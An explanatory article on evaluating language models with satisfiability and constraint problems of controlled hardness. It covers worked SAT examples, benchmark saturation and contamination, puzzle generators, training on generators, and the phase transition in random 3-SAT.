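# Testing whether language models reason with constraint problems of controlled hardness

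## What is a constraint problem, and why use one to test reasoning?

A constraint problem is a list of conditions on several unknowns, and a solution is a choice of values that meets every condition. Familiar examples include Sudoku, shift schedules, course timetables and packing objects into a crate. Zhang, Chen and Chen (2026) point out in *Satisfiability Solving with LLMs* that people already bring such problems to large language models, the text-generating programs behind chatbots. Researchers also use constraint problems to test whether these models work a problem out or reach the answer some other way.

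Accuracy alone cannot show whether a model reasoned its way to the right answers or relied on a superficial cue. If ninety of a hundred test problems have a solution, a pupil who writes "solvable" under every one scores 90% without solving any. Zhang and colleagues tested twelve models, the newest of them GPT-5, and found that high scores on the usual measures could go together with a tendency to call every problem solvable. A model can also use subtler cues, such as length when the unsolvable problems are mostly the long ones. A tester therefore needs problems in which she can control the cues and check the answers, and constraint problems allow both.

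### One formula, worked by hand

Most of these tests use the satisfiability problem, SAT for short. Its unknowns are variables that can be true or false. Its conditions are clauses, and a clause holds if at least one of the variables it lists has the stated value. In 3-SAT every clause lists three variables. Here is a small formula with four variables and five clauses:

$$(\lnot b \lor \lnot p \lor r) \land (\lnot b \lor \lnot p \lor \lnot r) \land (\lnot b \lor p \lor s) \land (b \lor r \lor \lnot s) \land (p \lor \lnot r \lor \lnot s)$$

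The sign ¬ means "not", ∨ means "or" and ∧ means "and". So the first clause holds if b is false, p is false, or r is true.

No clause forces a variable's value until its other two variables have values, so a solver has to start with a guess. Suppose it guesses that b and p are both true. The first clause can then hold only if r is true. But the second clause needs at least one of b, p and r to be false, so the guess was wrong. The solver then keeps b true and makes p false, which satisfies the first two clauses. The third clause now forces s to be true, and the fifth then forces r to be false. The fourth already holds because b is true.

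The outcome (b and s true, p and r false) is a witness, a full assignment of values that satisfies every clause, which anyone can check one clause at a time. A formula with at least one witness is satisfiable, and a formula with none is unsatisfiable. Four variables allow 2⁴ = 16 assignments, and six of them satisfy this formula.

Hazra, Venturato and colleagues (2024), in *Can Large Language Models Reason?*, put such formulas to language models as a puzzle about ordering food. Each variable becomes a dish and each clause becomes a person. A plain variable is a dish that the person likes, a negated variable one that the person dislikes. The model has to sort the dishes into those to order and those to leave, or report that no order works. A person is content if the order includes at least one dish they like or leaves out at least one they dislike. With b for burger, p for pie, r for ravioli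 and s for soup, the five clauses come out like this:

| Clause | Person | Likes | Dislikes |
|---|---|---|---|
| ¬b ∨ ¬p ∨ r | Mia | ravioli | burger, pie |
| ¬b ∨ ¬p ∨ ¬r | Tom | nothing | burger, pie, ravioli |
| ¬b ∨ p ∨ s | Eva | pie, soup | burger |
| b ∨ r ∨ ¬s | Leo | burger, ravioli | soup |
| p ∨ ¬r ∨ ¬s | Kim | pie | ravioli, soup |

The witness is now an order of burger and soup. Mia and Tom are content because there is no pie, Eva because there is soup, Leo because there is a burger, and Kim because there is no ravioli. The rule doesn't match real taste, since Eva counts as content even though she gets a burger she dislikes. Other stories would work equally well. *Evaluating Robustness of Reasoning Models on Parameterized Logical Problems* (Es-sebbani, Marquer and colleagues, 2026) retells its clauses as people joining a red or a blue team, as rules for locking doors, or as affinities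 among party guests, without changing the underlying logic.

### What a solver does, and what it can prove

A solver is a conventional program that follows the routine of the worked example. It picks a value for a variable, works out what that value forces, and backtracks when it reaches a contradiction. *Have Large Language Models Learned to Reason?* (Hazra, Venturato and colleagues, 2025) traces this loop to a 1962 algorithm that is still a key component of modern solvers. Modern solvers also add a new clause after a contradiction to avoid repeating it. In the example, making b and p both true led to a contradiction over r, so a solver would add the clause ¬b ∨ ¬p and never make both true again. This clause follows from the example's first two clauses, which differ only in the sign of r. Logicians call this kind of inference resolution.

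Finding a witness may take a long search, but checking one takes a single pass through the clauses. The absence of a witness is another matter. Let four more people join the table:

- one who likes burger and dislikes pie and ravioli
- one who likes burger, pie and soup
- one who likes burger and ravioli and dislikes pie
- one who likes pie and ravioli and dislikes burger

Now no order satisfies all nine people. Suppose first that the order includes the burger. Then Mia and Tom together rule out pie, Eva needs soup, Kim needs the ravioli left out, and the ninth person is left unsatisfied. Suppose instead that the order leaves out the burger. Then the sixth and eighth people rule out pie, the seventh needs soup, Leo then needs ravioli, and Kim is left unsatisfied. The proof had to rule out both cases, whereas a single order that satisfied everyone would have been enough to show that the problem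 had a solution.

Adding variables can multiply the branches, and only some unsatisfiable formulas still have short refutations. *Solver-Hard Is Not Model-Hard* (Verma, 2026) uses a 1985 result about pigeonhole formulas, which encode the impossible task of putting n + 1 pigeons into n holes with at most one pigeon per hole. The impossibility is easy to see, but a proof by resolution, the kind of inference modern solvers rely on, grows exponentially with n. No known type of proof stays short for every unsatisfiable formula.

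Because of this asymmetry, the tests come in two versions. In the decision version, as Hazra and colleagues define it, the model answers only yes or no. In the search version, a yes must come with a witness. Verma notes that a yes-or-no answer cannot establish that the model constructed or checked an assignment. A witness is better evidence, but on a small, easy formula the model could still find one by luck. For example, setting each of b, p, r and s by a coin flip satisfies the five clauses above with probability 6/16.

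### What "NP-complete" means for one small formula

Papers on these tests usually introduce 3-SAT as "NP-complete". NP is the class of problems whose proposed solutions a computer can check quickly, where "quickly" means in time that grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. A problem in NP is NP-complete if every other problem in NP can be translated into it quickly. A fast method for solving all 3-SAT formulas would therefore also give a fast method for scheduling, generalized Sudoku and many other problems. Hazra and colleagues chose 3-SAT partly because planning and much logical inference can be translated into it.

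The P versus NP question is whether such a fast method exists. It was still open in late November 2026, when Basu and Sabin (2026) reported on it in *Rumors swirl that AI models have already cracked math secrets*. Most computer scientists expect that no such method exists.

Older accounts often go further and assume that 3-SAT takes exponential time in the worst case. That assumption, the Exponential Time Hypothesis, was a conjecture, and it is false (Cook, 2026, *The Exponential Time Hypothesis is False*). *A $2^{o(n)}$ Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (Anthropic, October 2026) gives an algorithm whose running time has an exponent that grows more slowly than the number of variables n. An internal Claude model found the algorithm, and the result has a computer-checked proof. An OpenAI model independently proved a similar result. Neither result settles P versus NP, since a running time of this form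 can still outgrow every fixed power of n.

All of these statements are about how solving time grows, across all possible formulas, as the formulas get larger without limit, so they imply almost nothing about any one small formula. In *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, Szeider uses OpenAI's own choice of parameters to show that even the faster version of its new algorithm just tries every assignment in turn on any input with fewer than 2¹³¹⁰⁷¹ variables and clauses. No computer could store an input of that size. The largest formulas that Hazra and colleagues gave to language models in 2025 had ten variables, and therefore 1,024 possible assignments, which an ordinary laptop can check almost instantly.

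So a model's success or failure on a ten-variable formula doesn't reflect the limits of computation. A problem also doesn't have to belong to a hard class to make a useful test. Es-sebbani and colleagues build their test from 2-SAT, where each clause has at most two variables and fast methods have existed for decades.

### Two accounts of a right answer

Hazra and colleagues acknowledged in 2024 that what counts as reasoning may depend on whether one means common sense or logical deduction. They chose deduction and used a definition from the machine-learning researcher Léon Bottou. *From Machine Learning to Machine Reasoning* (Bottou, 2011) gives a "plausible" definition of reasoning as "algebraically manipulating previously acquired knowledge in order to answer a new question". "Algebraically" refers to rules for combining pieces into larger pieces.

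In the menu puzzle, the previously acquired knowledge is a handful of operations, such as choosing a dish, adding it to the order, seeing what that forces and backing up. The new question is this particular table of guests. A model reasons, in Bottou's sense, if it can combine those operations into a chain it has not seen before, however long the puzzle requires. Remembering facts about food would not count, which is one reason the puzzle appeals to Hazra and colleagues. They complain that common benchmarks mix retrieving world knowledge with manipulating it.

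Es-sebbani and colleagues instead ask whether a model has algorithmic competence that transfers between tasks or reuses task-specific patterns. This framing has the advantage of yielding predictions. If a model follows something like a solver's procedure, its answers should stay as accurate when testers reorder the clauses or change the names, and they should get worse mainly when the problem's structure gets harder. Bottou's definition concerns what happens between question and answer, which testers do not observe directly, so in practice studies that adopt it also have to look for outward consequences like these.

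The rival account is pattern matching, in which the model answers from features of the text that correlate with the right answer and never works through the conditions. Such features are called shortcuts. Hazra and colleagues suggest that a model could link a long prompt with the answer "no solution" and be right most of the time, because randomly generated formulas with few clauses per variable are nearly always satisfiable and those with many are nearly always unsatisfiable. The change between the two is abrupt and is known as a phase transition. Verma makes the same point about the ratio of clauses to variables, which a reader can find by counting, without any search. Hazra and colleagues compare this to Clever Hans, the horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was picking up cues from the people around him.

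A model that reasons and one that uses a shortcut should score the same on many formulas, because both methods give the same answer. Their scores should differ where the shortcut fails, such as on random formulas near the phase transition, where the number of clauses is a poor guide to the answer.

Much of the recent dispute is about reasoning models, which are language models trained to write out long intermediate work, called a reasoning trace, before they answer. Hazra and colleagues most closely studied DeepSeek R1, a 2025 reasoning model whose traces researchers can read.

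The line between the two accounts is less sharp than their labels suggest. Bottou wanted his definition to cover much simpler things than logic. One of his examples is a system that reads printed pages. Engineers train one part to separate the characters, another to recognize them and a third to judge which words are likely, then join the parts. He considers joining them a simple case of the same algebra, and he sees a "conceptual continuity" between it and formal inference. A language model that combines learned patterns in the right way might also count as reasoning under his definition.

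Solvers also use rules of thumb that exploit statistical features of a formula, such as starting with the variable that appears most often in the shortest clauses. Hazra and colleagues observe that these rules make solvers fast on easy formulas. A solver still checks every such choice against the clauses before it answers.

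## How do generated problems differ from a fixed set of questions?

A generator is a program that produces new instances, meaning particular formulas or puzzles, from chosen settings such as the number of variables. Most well-known tests of language models are fixed benchmarks, which are sets of questions that people write once and give to every new model. Several prominent fixed benchmarks stopped being useful within a year or two, which is a major reason to use generators. Generators avoid some of the causes of this problem but have other weaknesses.

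### How fixed benchmarks wear out

A fixed set of questions becomes saturated when the best models answer nearly everything correctly, so the scores no longer separate them. It can also become contaminated, meaning the questions or close copies of them get into the models' training data. The two problems are easy to confuse because both show up as high scores.

FrontierMath Tier 4 is an example of saturation. The research organisation Epoch AI commissioned its problems from mathematicians and kept nearly all of them unpublished. Most of these mathematicians were professors or postdocs who spent weeks on a small piece of research and condensed it into a question that a program could mark. Sina's *AI数学的最后一道高墙，塌了！GPT-6 Astra刷穿FrontierMath Tier 4* (2026) gives the best score at the launch in July 2025 as about 5%, and cites Epoch's remark that AI might not solve some of the problems for decades.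 Wolf (2025), in *FrontierMath benchmark shows AI struggling with advanced mathematics*, gives 6.3% for the leading model a few days later. By September 2026 the top score was 97.6%, which OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* lists for the model of that name. Astra also solved the one problem that no earlier model had solved, and Epoch declared Tier 4 saturated.

Contamination probably doesn't explain the rise. OpenAI funded FrontierMath and has access to 28 of 48 Tier 4 problems, so leakage should have helped its models most on those 28. Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* reports that an earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.4 Pro, solved 25% of those problems and 55% of the ones Epoch held back. With so few problems the gap could be chance, but it is the opposite of what we would expect from leakage. Jay Pantone, who wrote the last problem to be solved, said that earlier models had looked for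 numerical shortcuts, while Astra's solution was close to his own.

SWE-bench Verified shows what contamination looks like. It has 500 tasks from open-source Python projects, each requiring a model to write a code change that passes tests it cannot see. OpenAI released the set in August 2024 and abandoned it in February 2026. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes using GPT-5 to probe three other models for what they had memorized. Given only a task's ID, Gemini 3 Flash reproduced details of the task and the original programmer's fix, including the line numbers. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. One of them required a parameter that the task description never mentioned, and the model recalled in its reasoning trace which software version had introduced it.

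Those tasks were almost impossible because the answer key was faulty. OpenAI had engineers review 138 tasks that one of its models often failed, and they found serious flaws in 59.4%, mostly tests that rejected correct solutions. That percentage doesn't apply to the whole set, because OpenAI selected troublesome tasks, but at least 82 of the 500 tasks are flawed. If nobody could pass those honestly, the highest honest score would be about 84%, and the best published score was already 80.9%.

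OpenAI recommended a replacement, SWE-Bench Pro, and the best score on it rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. In *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, OpenAI then estimated that about 30% of SWE-Bench Pro's tasks were also broken, and withdrew the recommendation.

FrontierMath also had errors. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*, the June 2026 revision corrected 12 Tier 4 problems and removed 7, leaving 43. The 5% and 97.6% scores therefore come from somewhat different sets of problems, but this can explain little of the rise. At launch, all models together had solved three of the 50 problems. Even if all 19 faulty problems had been unanswerable, that would be just under 10% of the remaining 31.

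### Why memorising instances is hopeless

A generator makes it practically impossible to memorise the test. Take 3-SAT with ten variables. There are 120 ways to choose three of the ten, and each of the three can be plain or negated, which gives 120 × 2³ = 960 possible clauses. A random formula near the phase transition has about 43 clauses. The number of ordered lists of that length is

$$960^{43} \approx 10^{128}.$$

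Many of these lists are the same problem written differently. Shuffling the clauses (43! ways), renaming the variables (10! ways) or swapping true and false for any of the variables (2¹⁰ ways) doesn't change the logic. Dividing the number of lists by all three numbers still leaves more than 10⁶⁵ different problems. A computer that had written out a billion problems every second since the Big Bang would have written fewer than 10²⁷. So a freshly generated formula of this size is almost certainly new to any model.

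The argument does depend on the size of the problems. The five-clause formula about burgers and pies in the previous section used four variables. Four variables allow 32 clauses and 201,376 different sets of five, few enough that a lookup table could hold them all.

The argument is also incomplete at any problem size, because it rules out remembering the instance but not learning something about the generator. A model might learn a regularity, such as the tendency of formulas with many clauses to be unsatisfiable, or a procedure that solves the whole family, as schoolchildren learn to add numbers they have never seen. Both would give correct answers on formulas absent from the training data, but only the procedure involves working through the conditions.

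Some tests fall between a fixed set and a generator. GSM8K is a fixed benchmark of school word problems, and in 2024 GSM-Symbolic turned questions from it into templates with changeable names and numbers. A template prevents a model from recalling the answer, but the steps of the solution stay the same. *MathConstraint* (Pati, Li and colleagues, 2026) cites GSM-Symbolic as evidence that such superficial changes could move accuracy by tens of points. The models tested are long superseded, but the result shows why a score on the original wording was hard to interpret.

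| Kind of test | What changes between questions | What a model could bring from training |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed benchmark | nothing, since every model gets the same set | the answer itself |
| Templated variant | names and numbers | the sequence of steps |
| Generator | the conditions and how they interact | regularities of the generator, or a procedure for the family |

### Training on the generator

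Researchers now use puzzle generators to train models as well as test them, so what a model has learned in training matters more. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a problem many times, a checker scores the attempts, and an algorithm adjusts the model to make the successful ones more likely. A generator with an automatic checker can supply an unlimited number of such problems.

This means that practice on the generator can contaminate the test. Suppose a model has practised on a million formulas from one program. The next formula is new, but it has the same wording, comes from the same range of sizes and shares any statistical patterns the program produces. How much that matters depends on what the model learned from the practice. *FrontierMath Erdős*, by Adamczewski and Bloom, discusses a remark by the mathematician Terence Tao that contamination comes in degrees. At one extreme,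 a model reproduces a solution it has seen. Towards the other, it recombines known techniques in a way that can amount to legitimate research. Practice on a generator could fall almost anywhere in between. A tester can narrow this down by changing something that stayed constant in training and checking whether the improvement remains.

Zhao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *SATQuest*, ran this kind of experiment. Their generator has three independent settings.

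- **Instance.** The test formulas have 3 to 16 variables and four clauses per variable. They come in pairs, one unsatisfiable and one satisfiable. The program makes the satisfiable one by flipping signs in the other until a solution exists, so both have the same number of clauses, and counting clauses gives nothing away.
- **Problem type.** A model may have to decide whether a formula is satisfiable, find a witness, or satisfy as many clauses as it can. Two further types ask for a minimal set of clauses to delete so that the rest become satisfiable, or a minimal set that is already contradictory. In terms of the dinner party, these ask whom to send home so that the others can agree on an order, and which group of guests cannot agree even among themselves.
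- **Format.** The same formula can appear in logical notation, in the bare file format that solvers read, or as either of two stories about cookies.

A model gets credit for a decision only if it is right about both formulas in a pair, so a guess is less likely to earn credit. OpenAI's o3-mini, from early 2025, scored highest across all types and formats, at 56%. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small model, scored below 10%, and Zhao and colleagues chose it for training because it started with so little skill.

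They trained it on 3,000 pairs of formulas with three to eight variables. One copy learned to find witnesses in logical notation, another learned to satisfy as many clauses as possible in the same notation, and a third learned to find witnesses in a cookie story. Nearly all of the reward depended on a correct answer, with a small bonus for correct formatting.

Both copies trained on logical notation improved on their own task, including on formulas with more than eight variables. Training to satisfy as many clauses as possible also helped with finding witnesses, but the reverse was not true. Changing the format removed most of the benefit. The copy trained to find witnesses in logical notation barely improved on the stories, or even on the solver format, which contains the same clauses in plainer notation. The copy trained on stories learned little, which Zhao and colleagues attribute mainly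 to the model's weak starting point.

The gains on larger formulas are evidence that the model did not just memorise instances. They are also evidence against shortcuts that give only a yes or no, because these tasks ask for a full assignment. The model may still have learned rules of thumb that would help at any size, such as giving each variable the value that most of its clauses favour. Its failure across formats suggests that what it learned was tied to the notation. Zhao and colleagues think it overfitted to one style of working. A larger model with more varied practice might do better, but this experiment tested only one seven-billion-parameter model and cannot settle that.

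Other groups have also trained models on puzzles. Logic-RL, for example, used stories about knights who always tell the truth and knaves who always lie. Zhao and colleagues credit it with improving reasoning about narratives, but say their own problems are considerably larger and more complex.

Results from a more practical task are less encouraging. In *Can Large Language Models Reason and Optimize Under Constraints?*, Bernier, Ghamizi and colleagues (2026) had models of 8 to 32 billion parameters set the output of generators in an electricity grid. Training the models to imitate correct solutions improved the format of their answers but did not make the answers more physically feasible. Reinforcement learning brought modest gains on some grids.

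The limits on generators and voltages were much easier to meet than the power-flow equations, which explains why nearly every model, trained or not, met 55–60% of the conditions. On a grid with 14 junctions, one 8-billion-parameter model kept every generator and 98.7% of voltages within their limits, but it balanced the power flow at only 7.5% of the junctions, and at 6.25% after reinforcement learning. The reward was based on the share of conditions met, so a model could earn much of it by staying within the limits without solving the equations.

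### Answer keys, background knowledge and real work

In a generated test, a solver establishes whether each instance has a solution, and a checker tests any proposed solution against the conditions. This guarantees correctness far better than the hand-written answers in FrontierMath or the borrowed tests in SWE-bench do, but only for the formula that the solver received. If the English version of the problem differs from the formula, every instance of that type has the same mistake. Checkers can also have bugs. Pati and colleagues found that a filter in their graph software rejected valid graphs, and they had to bypass it. Requiring a certain answer also limits how hard a problem can be. Pati and colleagues discarded any instance that their solver could not settle within an hour.

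Generated problems usually need little world knowledge. Solving a 3-SAT formula requires only knowing what "and", "or" and "not" mean, whereas FrontierMath problems require years of specialised study in mathematics. Knowledge can still help with some generated families. MathConstraint, for example, includes famous combinatorics problems such as Ramsey graphs. If a model's training data contained the fact that any six people include three who all know one another or three who are all strangers, the model could answer the matching instance correctly without any search.

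Fixed benchmarks are more realistic than generated problems. Brand and Denain, writing for Epoch AI, say SWE-bench Verified tests the skills that real coding tools need, although mostly on simple bug fixes in familiar projects. But in METR's *Many SWE-bench passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), four maintainers of the original projects reviewed code changes that the automatic grader had accepted, and they would have rejected many of them. Synthetic puzzles are even further from practical work, and Bernier and colleagues object that they are disconnected from the complexity of engineering.

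A generator can produce somewhat realistic problems. For *ConstraintBench*, Tso, Schmittou and colleagues (2026) had a language model write business scenarios, such as shift rosters and delivery routes, and used a commercial solver to prove the best answer to each. GPT-5.2-pro did best of the six models tested, producing a plan that broke no rule in 65.0% of 200 tasks. The six models' average score ranged from 85.0% for choosing facility locations to 0.8% for assigning crews. The low score may mean that crew assignment is very hard, or that its wording misleads every model in the same way. Tso and colleagues did find that models misunderstood rules about duration, so a realistic story can make it harder to tell a reasoning failure from a misreading.

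### Making the test harder

When models saturate a fixed benchmark, someone has to write harder questions. Epoch AI has turned to unsolved mathematical conjectures, and GPT-6 Astra resolved two of the 68 that Adamczewski and Bloom selected. With a generator, a tester can produce harder problems by changing the settings and running the program again.

MathConstraint (Pati and colleagues, May 2026) covers 39 types of problem, with 266 instances in the easy set and 329 in the hard set. For each instance, a model must either give a witness or correctly state that none exists. The table shows the percentage of correct answers for six leading models of the time. The "verdict only" column is based only on whether the model's yes or no was correct, and the last column shows results when models could write and run Python code with solvers available.

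| Model | Easy set | Hard set | Hard set, verdict only | Hard set, with Python |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 87.6 | 66.9 | 79.0 | 80.9 |
| Grok 4.20 | 85.0 | 58.1 | 67.8 | 66.6 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 84.2 | 51.7 | 67.2 | 72.9 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 85.3 | 42.6 | 56.8 | 77.5 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 72.6 | 24.9 | 76.3 | 62.3 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 75.2 | 18.5 | 72.0 | 70.5 |

Without Python, models scored 72.6–87.6% on the easy set and 18.5–66.9% on the harder set. This shows that the generator could restore headroom, the room above the best current score, and separate models that had similar scores on the easy set.

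The size of the fall is harder to interpret, because part of it comes from how Pati and colleagues selected the instances. They included an instance in the hard set only if at least one leading model failed it. Suppose six models each solve 90% of a pool of problems, with independent errors. The rule excludes the 53% of problems (0.9⁶) that all six solve. Each model's accuracy on the rest is (0.90 − 0.53)/(1 − 0.53), or about 79%, a drop of 11 points even though no problem has become harder. The hard set also has 14 more problem types than the easy one, and some of the easy instances came with part of the solution filled in.

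The models may still have been reasoning despite the fall in scores. GPT-5.5 answered two-thirds of the hard set correctly, and a correct answer on a satisfiable instance required a witness. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored lowest of the six, but it ran without its developer's extended thinking option, and with Python it solved 70.5%. Its score was low partly because it often declared problems satisfiable and then gave a witness that failed. It recognised only 16.8% of the unsatisfiable instances. A program that always answered "unsatisfiable" would have scored 30.7% on the hard set, higher than both Sonnet and Flash-Lite.

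Pati and colleagues published both sets as fixed files so that later results would be comparable. This makes the sets vulnerable to contamination and saturation, like any other fixed benchmark. Only a new run of the generator gives fresh instances.

The settings also control difficulty only loosely. From the easy set to the hard set, the solver's median time per instance rose from 0.20 to 2.52 seconds, and the models' accuracy fell. Within the hard set, though, the logarithm of solver time correlated only weakly with the models' accuracy (−0.15), so instances that took the solver longer were only slightly harder for the models.

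## What makes a constraint problem hard, and how is the hardness set?

A tester can make problems harder by adding variables or clauses, leaving fewer solutions, asking for a longer answer, lengthening the chain of consequences that follows a guess, or choosing unsolvable problems that take a long proof to show they have no solution. These settings make different parts of the work harder, and changing one usually changes others too.

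### Number of variables

Each extra true/false variable doubles the number of possible assignments. Ten variables allow 1,024, twenty allow about a million, and 75 allow about 4 × 10²². The search space is the number of assignments a solver would face if it tried them one by one.

For logic grid puzzles the calculation is different. Lin, Le Bras and colleagues (2025), in *ZebraLogic*, generate puzzles about N houses in a row whose occupants differ in M attributes, such as name, drink and hobby. The N values of one attribute can go to the houses in N! orders (N × (N − 1) × … × 1), so the number of possible grids is

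$$(N!)^M.$$

Three houses with four attributes give 6⁴ = 1,296 grids, and six houses with six attributes give about 1.4 × 10¹⁷.

The size of the search space is easy to calculate, but it doesn't depend on the clues. If the clues just listed who lives where, a six-by-six puzzle would need no deduction, yet its search space would still be 1.4 × 10¹⁷. Adding variables also lengthens the prompt, because at the same clause density (clauses per variable, written α), a formula with twice as many variables has twice as many clauses. A model might do worse on the larger formula partly for that reason.

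### Clause density and the phase transition

In *Where the Really Hard Problems Are* (1991), Cheeseman, Kanefsky and Taylor asked why NP-complete problems are so often easy in practice. One of their examples was the Hamilton circuit, a closed route that visits every point of a network exactly once. They generated random networks with different average numbers of links per point and ran a backtracking search on each. Sparse networks almost never had a circuit, and the search established this quickly because every route it tried soon hit a dead end. Dense networks had so many circuits that the search quickly found one. Searches took longest at intermediate densities, where the probability that a circuit exists climbs steeply from almost 0 to almost 1.

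They found the same pattern in random satisfiability problems and in graph colouring, where linked points must get different colours. Earlier researchers had called graph colouring "almost always easy". Cheeseman and colleagues explained that those researchers' random graphs, once simplified, rarely fell in the narrow range where hard ones occur. They borrowed the term "phase transition" from physics, where a small change in temperature, for example, can turn a liquid into a solid.

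Varying the clause density of random 3-SAT formulas changes how hard they are to solve. In *Experimental results on the crossover point in random 3-SAT*, Crawford and Auton (1996) generated several million formulas using a recipe they credit to *Hard and Easy Distributions of SAT Problems* (Mitchell, Selman and Levesque, 1992). For each clause, a program draws three different variables at random and negates each with probability one half. With 200 variables, the share of satisfiable formulas dropped from almost all to almost none as the density rose, and the solver's effort peaked where about half were satisfiable.

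Papers on language models usually put the transition at α ≈ 4.267. This value is a prediction from the cavity method, a technique from statistical physics. *Threshold Values of Random K-SAT from the Cavity Method* (Mertens, Mézard and Zecchina) uses it to calculate thresholds for clauses of several lengths. The method has a good record, but mathematicians have not justified it in general, and their proofs for 3-SAT have only come close to the predicted value.

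In 1999 Ehud Friedgut proved that the transition becomes sharp as formulas grow, but his proof left open whether it settles at a fixed density. It does, for every clause length of three or more. Gamarnik (2026), in *The satisfiability conjecture for random k-SAT formulas*, credits the first proof to Carenini and explains a second that an OpenAI model found shortly afterwards. Zakharov (2026), in *Threshold existence for random NAE-k-SAT and random hypergraph 2-colourability*, notes that Carenini's argument does not identify the density.

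*An upper bound of 4.268 for the random 3-SAT satisfiability threshold* (Vorobyev, 2026) gives the tightest upper bound, with a computer-checked proof that large random formulas with 4.268 clauses per variable are almost always unsatisfiable. The lower bound it gives is only 3.52. Simulations in *Revisiting the cavity-method threshold for random 3-SAT* (Lundow, 2017) point to a threshold of at most 4.262, if an assumption about how the data behave in larger formulas is right. The disagreement hardly matters for tests of language models, because it amounts to a twentieth of a clause on a ten-variable formula.

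### Why effort peaks at the transition

A formula with few clauses per variable usually has many solutions, so a solver can still reach one even if it guesses badly. When there are many clauses per variable, almost every guess quickly leads to a contradiction, so the solver can rule out whole branches after setting a few variables.

Near the transition, formulas have few solutions or none, but many partial assignments that look promising. The solver may set most of the variables before it reaches a contradiction, then backtrack and repeat nearly the same work. Cheeseman and colleagues saw a colouring program backtrack all the way to the start for this reason. They add that near-solutions tend to differ from one another in many places, so a program usually cannot turn one into a solution with a few small changes.

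This explains the easy-hard-easy pattern. Zhang and colleagues reproduced it with a modern solver, MiniSat, on random formulas with 75 variables. The median number of guesses rose to a peak near α = 4.26 and then fell. Cheeseman and colleagues also found a peak among networks and graphs that they had built to have a solution, so the peak does not depend on including unsolvable problems.

The pattern describes typical formulas, and researchers disagree somewhat about the exceptions. Gent and Walsh (1996), in *The satisfiability constraint gap*, call the usual picture inadequate because they found a region where problems have few constraints and are mostly satisfiable, but vary greatly in difficulty. Crawford and Auton looked for hard formulas in that region and found none. The hardest formula they found there was many times easier than the easiest unsatisfiable formula near the transition.

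A phase transition doesn't by itself make a problem hard. Random 2-SAT formulas pass from satisfiable to unsatisfiable at exactly one clause per variable, but fast algorithms solve them at every ratio of clauses to variables.

### Number of solutions

The average number of solutions of a random 3-SAT formula takes only a few lines to work out. Pick any one assignment and draw a random clause. The clause fails only if all three of its variables have the wrong value, which happens with probability 1/8, so the assignment survives with probability 7/8. It survives m independent clauses with probability (7/8)^m. There are 2ⁿ assignments, so the expected number of survivors is

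$$E = 2^n \left(\tfrac{7}{8}\right)^m.$$

For ten variables this gives about 71 solutions at 20 clauses, 3.3 at 43 clauses and 0.02 at 80.

The probability that a formula is satisfiable can't be larger than E, because every satisfiable formula contributes at least one solution to the average. At 80 clauses, then, at most about 2% of ten-variable formulas are satisfiable. As the number of variables grows, E shrinks towards zero whenever the density is above the value at which E = 1:

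$$\alpha = \frac{\ln 2}{\ln (8/7)} \approx 5.19.$$

So the threshold cannot be higher than 5.19. It is much lower, because a minority of formulas with enormous numbers of solutions can keep the average high after most formulas have lost all of theirs. Solutions come in bunches. For example, if a formula leaves ten variables free to take either value, every solution comes with 1,023 others that differ only in those variables. Crawford and Auton found that half of random 200-variable formulas are satisfiable at about 854 clauses, where the equation still gives an average of 48 billion solutions.

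One remedy, used by Díaz, Kirousis and colleagues (2008) in *A new upper bound for 3-SAT*, is to count only the solutions that stop working whichever false variable is changed to true. In the five-guest dinner from the first section, six orders satisfy everyone, but only two of them, burger with soup and pie with ravioli and soup, stop working whichever dish is added. Any satisfiable formula has at least one such solution, because one can take any acceptable order and keep adding dishes until any further dish would make it unacceptable. The average number of these solutions reaches zero at a lower density than the average number of all solutions does, and with further refinements the method lowered the upper bound to 4.4898.

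The number of solutions also doesn't determine how close a formula is to having none. In Gamarnik's exposition, a variable is frozen if it has the same value in every solution. Adding a clause can make a satisfiable formula unsatisfiable only if all three of the clause's variables are frozen at the values the clause rules out. If f of the n variables are frozen, a random clause makes the formula unsatisfiable with probability about (f/2n)³. None of the four dishes in the dinner example is frozen, so no single extra guest could have made the dinner impossible.

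### Small formulas blur the transition

The threshold of 4.267 applies to formulas with very many variables. With few variables, the halfway point comes at a higher density. The table combines the halfway points that Crawford and Auton report with the average from the equation above.

| Variables | Clauses at which half of formulas are satisfiable | Clauses per variable | Average number of solutions there |
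|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | about 19 | 6.3 | 0.6 |
| 20 | about 91 | 4.55 | 5.5 |
| 200 | about 854 | 4.27 | 48 billion |

With three variables, each clause rules out exactly one of the eight assignments, so the formula becomes unsatisfiable only when all eight possible clauses have been drawn. Random draws often repeat a clause, so it takes about 19 draws to have an even chance of collecting all eight.

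For ten variables, the halfway point must lie between the first two rows. Crawford and Auton fitted two equations to their data, and extending them to ten variables gives 48 and 55 clauses. Both are rough estimates, since the data covered only 20 to 300 variables. Still, they imply that a ten-variable formula with 43 clauses, at the textbook threshold, is more likely than not to be satisfiable.

The change is also more gradual in small formulas. At six clauses per variable, formulas with ten variables have 0.34 solutions on average, so up to about a third of them could still be satisfiable. With 200 variables, the average is less than one billionth. Hazra and colleagues, whose formulas had at most ten variables, allowed for this by defining the hard region as the whole range of densities where both satisfiable and unsatisfiable formulas occur.

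Formulas of this size have at most 1,024 assignments to check, and solver effort has barely started to grow. The "hard" ones are therefore still trivial to solve, though slightly less so than the formulas on either side. Zhang and colleagues chose 75 variables because that was enough to show a clear transition while the formula still fitted in a prompt.

### Settings that move together

The satisfiability ratio is the share of assignments that solve an instance, which is also the chance of solving it by guessing at random. Its average over random formulas is E/2ⁿ = (7/8)^m, which depends only on the number of clauses, m. The table shows how this ratio changes with size and density.

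| Variables | Clauses | Clauses per variable | Average number of solutions | Average satisfiability ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 20 | 2 | 71 | 1 in 14 |
| 10 | 43 | 4.3 | 3.3 | 1 in 310 |
| 10 | 80 | 8 | 0.02 | 1 in 44,000 |
| 20 | 40 | 2 | 5,023 | 1 in 210 |
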